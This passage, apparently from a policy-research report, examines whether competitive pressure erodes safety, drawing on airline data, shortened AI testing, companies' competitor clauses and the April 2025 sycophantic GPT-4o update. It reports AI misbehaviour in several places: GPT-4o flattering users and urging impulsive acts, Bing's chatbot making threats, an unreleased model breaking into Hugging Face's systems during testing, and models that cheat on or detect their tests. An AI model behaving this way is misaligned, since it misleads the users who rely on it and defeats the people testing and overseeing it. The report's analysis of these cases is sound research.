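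The effect seemed largest at the 15 smallest airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, which included American, Delta and United. Accidents were too rare to prove that the groups differed, so she also studied incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious injury or major damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. The link was weaker at medium-sized airlines, and the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, which could distort these results. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ from small ones because they can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

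Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, points out that three quarters of Rose's accident data predate deregulation of the industry. Her result might reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could replace their fleets with safer jets sooner. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, partly answer this objection, because they again found more accidents at less profitable airlines in data that extend further past deregulation.

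Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, studied the price of jet fuel, a cost that rises for all airlines at once. In US data from 1990 to 2014, a 10 percent rise in that price led to about 8 or 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents three months later. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. The effect of fuel prices was statistically significant only at a delay of three months, which makes the result less secure. Stamolampros found no clear effect of market concentration, so the evidence for harm from high costs is stronger than the evidence for harm from many rivals.

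Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely at those whose profits were close to their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent that profits deviated from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. An airline just short of its goal may therefore be more tempted to save on safety than one in deep financial trouble, which the bankruptcy theory does not predict.

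### Accident rates after deregulation

The United States deregulated its airlines between 1978 and 1983. Until then, the government had suppressed price competition, and economists argued that airlines competed on service instead, as Rose recounts in another paper. This is an example of displacement. Many people feared that once airlines could compete on price, they would skimp on qualities passengers cannot see, such as safety.

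Savage found that deaths per passenger mile on large airlines kept falling after deregulation, and that by the mid-1990s the risk was half that of 1980, even after a run of five terrible crashes. However, accidents per departure, which had fallen quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, leveled off around 1980, well above where the earlier trend would have taken them. Savage attributes this to a pause in the progress of aviation technology and doubts that deregulation caused it. By contrast, Raghavan and Rhoades found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978.

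Other warning signs did not show up in the accident figures. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10 percent of pilots reported frequent pressure to fly with equipment faults prohibited by the rules, and another 40 percent reported occasional pressure. The union was hardly neutral, but pilots at loss-making airlines were also more likely to think that maintenance had worsened. From 1991 to 1995, new airlines had 50 percent more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees airline safety, had four inspectors per airline in 1978 and 1.5 in 1985.

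Savage estimates that financial stress caused about 2.5 extra deaths a year and that deregulation as a whole caused 9 to 12, mostly because small commuter planes replaced jets on some routes. Both figures are crude, and the first relies on Rose's results. Deregulation also made flying cheaper, which drew people out of their cars and prevented an estimated 200 to 300 road deaths a year.

### Applying the evidence to AI

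The protein data support the view that people rush mainly when others are chasing the same prize. When few rivals wanted the same protein, ordinary laboratories were about as careful as the structural-genomics groups. If AI companies behave similarly, a training limit that removed the frontier prize would relieve much of the pressure to race. But scientists rush even though the runner-up keeps most of the reward, so some pressure could remain if the limit left a modest advantage for launching a new product first.

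The airline data suggest that a limit could also reduce spending on safety. If AI became a commodity, thin margins might lead companies to cut that spending, and the financially weaker developers would probably cut first. Rose suggested that her results could help the FAA decide which airlines to inspect more closely, and an AI regulator could likewise watch companies under financial strain more closely.

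However, such a regulator would have trouble seeing the effect. Airlines can hardly hide a crash, yet Rose needed 30 years of records to detect a link between profits and accidents. AI companies release only a few major models a year, and the worst failures they test for may never have happened. A long period without a disaster would be weak evidence that companies were as careful as before.

Airlines also had to meet detailed federal rules on maintenance, equipment and training throughout deregulation, even when inspectors were scarce. These rules may be one reason financial pressure did so little damage. Rules for AI are newer and looser, so the same pressure could have a larger effect.

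Repeat customers offered little protection even in the airline industry. In the research that Stamolampros reviews, a crash typically cost an airline only about 1 percent of its market value, or 2.5 percent if the airline seemed at fault. In a chapter on competition over safety, Savage finds that mainstream airlines barely try to be safer than one another, because of market failures. AI customers, who also struggle to judge safety, are more likely to leave over wrong or slow answers than over shortened tests for dangerous abilities.

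AI also differs in who is at risk. An airline crash mostly kills the airline's own customers and crew, and a flawed protein structure mostly wastes the time of other scientists, who can solve the structure again. A dangerous AI system could do irreparable harm to outsiders. Its developer would bear a smaller share of the damage than an airline does, so the same competitive pressure could lead the developer to give up more safety.

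## Shortened safety tests and competitor clauses at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Under competitive pressure, an AI company can spend less time testing a model before release or relax its own rules about how safe a model must be. Testers have told journalists how little time they get. Companies have stated in published policies when a rival's conduct would change what they require.

### Testing times since GPT-4

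Safety testers try to find out what harm a model could do if people misuse it or it acts on its own. They might ask it how to grow a dangerous virus or test whether it can break into a computer network. OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

In May 2024, OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One source said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the OpenAI team that assesses catastrophic risks agreed that the launch date had compressed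 the tests and said that the team was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its staff.

GPT-4o roughly matched OpenAI's previous best model on English text, and its main attractions were its voice, speed and lower price. OpenAI still rushed the tests for the most serious dangers. This suggests that ordinary product competition, and not only a race to lead in capability, can shorten such tests, although one launch is weak evidence.

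In April 2025, the Financial Times reported similar cuts to testing time before the release of o3, a reasoning model. Eight people said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days for their assessments, with fewer resources than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called this reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. A few days might have been too short even for GPT-4, since testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

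OpenAI answered that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested near-final versions of its models. Both methods can save time without weakening the tests. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and testers who start on a near-final version don't have to wait for the last stage of training. But automated tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of in advance, and the last stage of training may change the model after the testers have finished.

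Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which relies heavily on automated tests. Every model the policy covers goes through these tests. If its scores stay below preset levels, an internal committee may clear it without further work. The committee can also order a "deep dive," which may involve human experts or laboratory studies. The policy therefore allows a model to be released after a few days of tests, if the automated tests are good enough to show when longer testing is needed.

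Testers complained again in July 2026, when some told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Outside researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with capped usage, so they could not finish large tests before release. OpenAI began to address the access problem in November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would carry out assessments inside the company.

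Most of these testers spoke anonymously, and Axios did not say how many there were. They agree that testing times have fallen, but their accounts do not show how much worse the testing became. In Hill and Stein's experiment, structural biologists planned to finish six months sooner when they imagined having a rival, but they planned to drop only a few of their checks. Testers with less time may likewise work harder or do the most important tests first.

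### Late and missing safety reports

Companies usually publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its card in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. When a card comes late, the public is using the model before outsiders can check the tests. The tests themselves may still have been done on time, because a company may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results.

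OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. If companies report in detail only on frontier models, and a training limit moves competition to other products, outsiders will see less of that competition. OpenAI's practice has since changed. Its *Safety* page for October 2026 lists an addendum to an earlier system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, an incremental release.

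### Releases that companies delayed

Companies do sometimes delay a release for testing. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months, and in July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra, then its most capable forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it could not rule this out. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model rated High makes known kinds of severe harm much more likely, while one rated Critical could create a new kind. In hacking, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused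 internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) points out that this may be the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

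OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on September 1 the company rated its Astra model Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI slowed down although its rivals had not promised to do the same, which would be irrational in a pure prisoner's dilemma. The danger had also become hard to ignore after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test in July. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, enough danger gives a company a selfish reason to slow down.

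### Competition and other causes of short tests

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. But tests can also become shorter or less adequate for other reasons, and a training limit would not affect all these causes in the same way.

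One explanation for shorter tests is that companies release models more often. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes this to progress in reasoning, which lets the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs." Suppose a company has 26 weeks a year for testing. A single release gets all 26, but ten releases get 2.6 weeks each, even though the total hasn't changed. A cap on pretraining would do little about this, because it would still allow frequent releases from post-training. The number of releases also depends on competition, since a company without rivals might be content to release two models a year.

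Frequent releases would matter less if small updates needed little testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework normally requires no extra safety measures for a model adapted from one below the High level, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a big jump in capability. This rule saves effort where the original tests still apply, but it offers less protection against problems other than dangerous capability, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

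A testing schedule meant to keep a company careful can also rush its testers and make the tests worse, even without pressure from rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first required itself to repeat its tests every three months. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.

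Good tests have become expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test that used serious software flaws unknown to the public. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Larger tests also need more computing power. A company under less competitive pressure might be more willing to pay, but the tests would still be expensive.

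The models are also harder to measure. Many now score so highly on the standard hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that some models cheat or recognize that they are being tested. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do AI research well enough to reach one of its danger thresholds. But it admitted that that ability was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. A limit that slowed the arrival of new abilities would give testers more time to invent better tests, even if the companies competed as fiercely as before.

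Chan largely blames the fact that outside testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to show testers their unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side." He thinks this leads to short testing periods and poor access. If he is right, a law guaranteeing testers access and a minimum testing period would improve testing without a limit on training.

More time for testing just before release would still leave some risks in place. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, well before customers see it. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, which is a reason to test models at intervals during training. It is also an advantage of a training limit over rules that apply only at release.

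### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

The Preparedness Framework also says that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove that they are.

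Suppose, with made-up numbers, that OpenAI's model blocks 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60 percent. People whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's strictness prevents less harm than before. Under its competitor clause, OpenAI might then lower its rate to 70 percent, but not to 60. If every other company had the same clause, all of them could gradually weaken their safeguards toward the level of the least careful company. The clause would not lead that company to weaken its own safeguards, because no rival's would be weaker.

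Anyone who downloads a free model can remove its safeguards, so free models make the lowest level of protection very low. A model like GLM-5.3, which wrote working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, might lead OpenAI to consider using its competitor clause. But the clause's wording doesn't make clear whether a company some months behind counts as another "frontier AI model developer."

Under the framework, a rival can trigger the clause just by training a high-risk system. OpenAI's announcement is narrower and mentions only a rival that "releases" one. The two may not differ much in practice, because OpenAI could hardly confirm what a rival had trained in secret until the model was released.

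A limit on frontier training would prevent some of these triggers by stopping rivals from building more dangerous systems, but rivals could still release systems they had already trained. The limit could also make the clause easier to use over time. If the most capable models stopped improving while free models caught up, OpenAI could more plausibly argue that weaker safeguards on its own model added little to the overall risk. That would often be true, since strict safeguards do less good once the same dangerous ability is available for free. But using the clause would still reduce safety work during a limit meant to ease the pressure to race.

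Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported immediate objections to the clause from critics such as Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. They also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk." According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching levels that had been only hypothetical in the document. The clause may therefore change.

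### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter protections for more capable models. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. This pledge depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of what rivals were training or releasing. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

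Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will by itself keep up its existing protections against people who want help with known biological weapons. It recommends that every developer of more dangerous systems make a strong argument that those systems will not cause a catastrophe, but says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

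An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The promises to delay apply to what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If competitors also have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match their safety. If only one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily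 delay.

These promises to delay depend on what competitors have developed or will soon develop, so a training limit would directly affect them. Suppose Anthropic had built a highly capable model just before a limit took effect, and inspectors confirmed that everyone else was a year away. Anthropic would have to hold the model back until it could make its case for safety. Without the limit, a suspicion that a rival was close would free Anthropic from that duty. Even with the limit, Anthropic would be freed from it if a developer outside the agreement was about to build such a model without adequate precautions.

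The two companies' clauses also work differently when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it may lower its safeguards, so it has to keep them in place while it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or that its competitors are careful, and may otherwise proceed. Anthropic stresses that it may still pause whenever it thinks fit, and that it would strongly consider doing so in cases the appendix does not cover, but outsiders cannot hold it to this statement of intent as they could to a pledge.

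A company may relax a safety policy for reasons other than competition. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model to which it applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It gave a technical reason, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model and that few employees would be able to steal one. The timing does not show that competition caused the change, though it may look suspicious.

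### How far a training limit would reach these policies

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included a looser competitor clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A limit on training would not satisfy this condition unless the agreement also covered rivals' safety practices.

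| Policy | What changes the company's duties | A rival's training or release? | Likely effect of a limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Either, but a release is easier to confirm | Fewer new dangerous systems, but no protection against releases of existing ones |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its own models outgrow its own safeguards | Neither | A pause becomes less likely to be needed |
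| Anthropic, 2026 | Competitors are far behind, or all of them are careful | Training | Better evidence about competitors, if there are inspections |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others adopt similar measures, or fail to | Neither | None, unless the agreement covers safety measures |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Both counts include Anthropic, which has since replaced the policy METR examined.

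California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, as METR notes. But the companies write the frameworks themselves, so a company that lowered its safeguards under its own competitor clause would apparently still be complying.

### Whether one company should hold back alone

Anthropic defends dropping its pledge by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic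 also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported.

The best free model trails the best public model by only about three months, which strengthens this argument when the delay is long. If a company held back a new model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, others could be giving away an equally good one by the time it was released. A three-week delay would use up less than a quarter of the three-month lead. So the argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against giving testers a few weeks instead of a few days.

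Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen." It gave up the pledge because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

Critics reply that a pledge is worth most when rivals are racing, since that is when a company is most tempted to abandon it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the discussion under the post, a critic quoted this passage and replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken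 its commitments, and that some had stopped believing in any company's safety promises.

That loss of trust matters if the race is a stag hunt. If Anthropic's reversal makes other companies doubt each other's promises, some may cut their own tests, even if Anthropic remains just as careful. A conditional promise could rebuild some trust, because a company can keep it without fear of being exploited. But others need to know when it applies, and Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell. Inspections under a training limit could supply some of that information.

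## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, a failure without new frontier training

AI companies' safety policies mostly concern new and more dangerous models, but a company can also do harm by changing a model it already offers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It came from new post-training and needed no larger pretraining run.

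### How user ratings entered the reward

The second of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a pretrained model and train it on good answers written by people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the engineers decide how much each signal counts.

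The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.2. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

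The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have caused the damage. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, such as pleasure at hearing that a business plan is brilliant, and not any regret a year later.

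OpenAI had reasons to expect trouble. The Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, already included a rule against flattering users, as Fortune pointed out. Some employees had also warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, OpenAI had trained versions of it heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. Those versions showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Post-training could therefore greatly increase a model's popularity with little gain in capability.

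### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced employees chatted with the model to judge how it behaved. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared reactions from a small group of users who tried the new version.

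The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users preferred the updated version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

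Some of the expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's own specialists had identified the problem before the launch.

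OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update despite its good results. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call."

### The withdrawal and its aftermath

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

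OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the previous version, from March, was also too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

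OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behavior, such as deception, as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was less flattering, and many users disliked it and found it cold. Altman then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). A company that reduces flattery can therefore lose some customers' goodwill, and a rival may benefit.

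### Competition or a missing test

OpenAI did not mention rivals in either account, though they were active at the time. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier, and the newsletter in which Goldman (2025) covered the withdrawal, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, also noted an upgrade by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But AI companies release products so often that almost any launch will fall close to a rival's. Nobody has reported a fixed deadline like the one that shortened the tests before GPT-4o's original launch, and holding back a subtle update for a week or two would probably have done OpenAI little harm.

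Competition may have had more influence on what OpenAI measured. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company, which was under great pressure to justify its valuation. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement," as Semafor reported in *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025). Competition can strengthen a company's motive to get people to use its product more and pay for it, but a company without rivals would have that motive too.

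The lack of a sycophancy test explains more of the decision. A bad score might have persuaded managers unmoved by a tester's unease. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so a company facing similar competition was evidently able to develop one. Still, the missing test cannot explain why OpenAI overrode the doubts its testers raised. OpenAI trusted the measurements it had, which mostly recorded how much users liked the model. Racing pressure was probably a background cause at most.

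### Bing chat in February 2023

Competition is easier to see in an earlier case. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and presented it as a reinvention of search. Microsoft was trying to win users from Google, which had declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT launched a few months earlier.

In long conversations, Bing's chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft's review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers. Long sessions seemed to confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said that most people would not run into this problem, and that it could not develop such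 a product "solely in the lab."

Soon afterward, Microsoft limited each conversation to six turns. It could have set this limit before the launch, and longer test conversations might have shown the need for it. In the first week, 71 percent of users gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. As with GPT-4o, good average ratings hid serious failures in some conversations.

Competition with Google gave Microsoft a strong reason to launch early. But Microsoft released the chatbot as a limited preview, and it might have wanted such a trial even without a rival, because it knew little about how people would use the product.

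### What a training limit would have changed

A cap on pretraining would not have prevented the GPT-4o update, because the underlying model already existed. Even a pause on all frontier training might have allowed it, because GPT-4o was nearly a year old and OpenAI had just released the more capable o3. A limit would have covered the update only if it restricted the routine post-training of older products. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year.

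A training limit's effect on Bing's chatbot would have depended on when the limit began. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. If the limit had stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4, Microsoft would not have had that model, though a weaker one might also have behaved strangely in long conversations. If the limit had begun after that training, Microsoft could still have launched the chatbot when it did.

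A limit could still affect updates indirectly. With no larger model to build, a company might assign more people to checking its existing products. But if competition moved to updates, the company might judge them mainly by their popularity.

### Competition for users' attention

Companies with equally capable models have more reason to compete on engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product.

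OpenAI's conduct in late 2025 fits this expectation. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals," the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert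 review and extensive testing. The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2. In 2026, ChatGPT's market share nevertheless fell below half for the first time (Hale, 2026).

It is less clear whether such competition makes chatbots more flattering. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain they were right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher (by about 9 percent, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint) and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery.

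*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no sign that companies were making their models more sycophantic. The researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and measured how often each model's arguments supported what the user was already inclined to do. All the models were sycophantic, but there was no upward trend after 2024. In an experiment with 1,500 people, participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one and were slightly less likely to choose it again.

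These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. People may like roughly the amount they already get, in which case competition would discourage companies from removing flattery but wouldn't push them to add more. Conlon and Schwardmann compared models only on the first reply to each message, so they would have missed flattery that builds up over long conversations or draws on a chatbot's memory of the user.

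Companies can also compete for customers who care less about a chatbot's charm. CTech's *"Code red": OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* reported that in 2026 OpenAI planned to shift its focus from consumers to coding tools and business customers because of Anthropic's success with them. Businesses that pay for working code gain little from flattery. But OpenAI was also building advertising into ChatGPT, as DT Next reported in *High-wire act*, and advertising usually earns more when people spend longer with a product.

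A training limit would remove some of the events that set off these contests. Gemini 3 was a new frontier model, and without it Altman might not have declared his code red in December. But Turley gave his warning in October, before Gemini 3 appeared. By then Google had briefly topped the app store with a popular image generator, and a limit on frontier training would probably have allowed that generator.

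## Reasoning models and how far post-training can carry a race

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more popular without making it much more capable. But post-training can also raise capability, and how much it does so affects how far a cap on pretraining can ease the pressure to race. In the two-firm example with an unchanged prize, a cap relieved a fifth of the pressure if post-training was half as productive as training, and none if it was equally productive.

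OpenAI got from GPT-1 to GPT-4 largely by increasing pretraining about a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 increased pretraining another tenfold, and OpenAI soon retired it. By then companies had turned to reasoning models, which learn to work step by step mainly in post-training.

### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

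Most leading companies reveal little about how they train reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek revealed much more about R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, when R1 came out in January 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken R1, but its training method is still instructive.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with V3-Base, a model DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers and programming tasks that a computer can test by running the code. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning or showed the model how a person would solve the problem.

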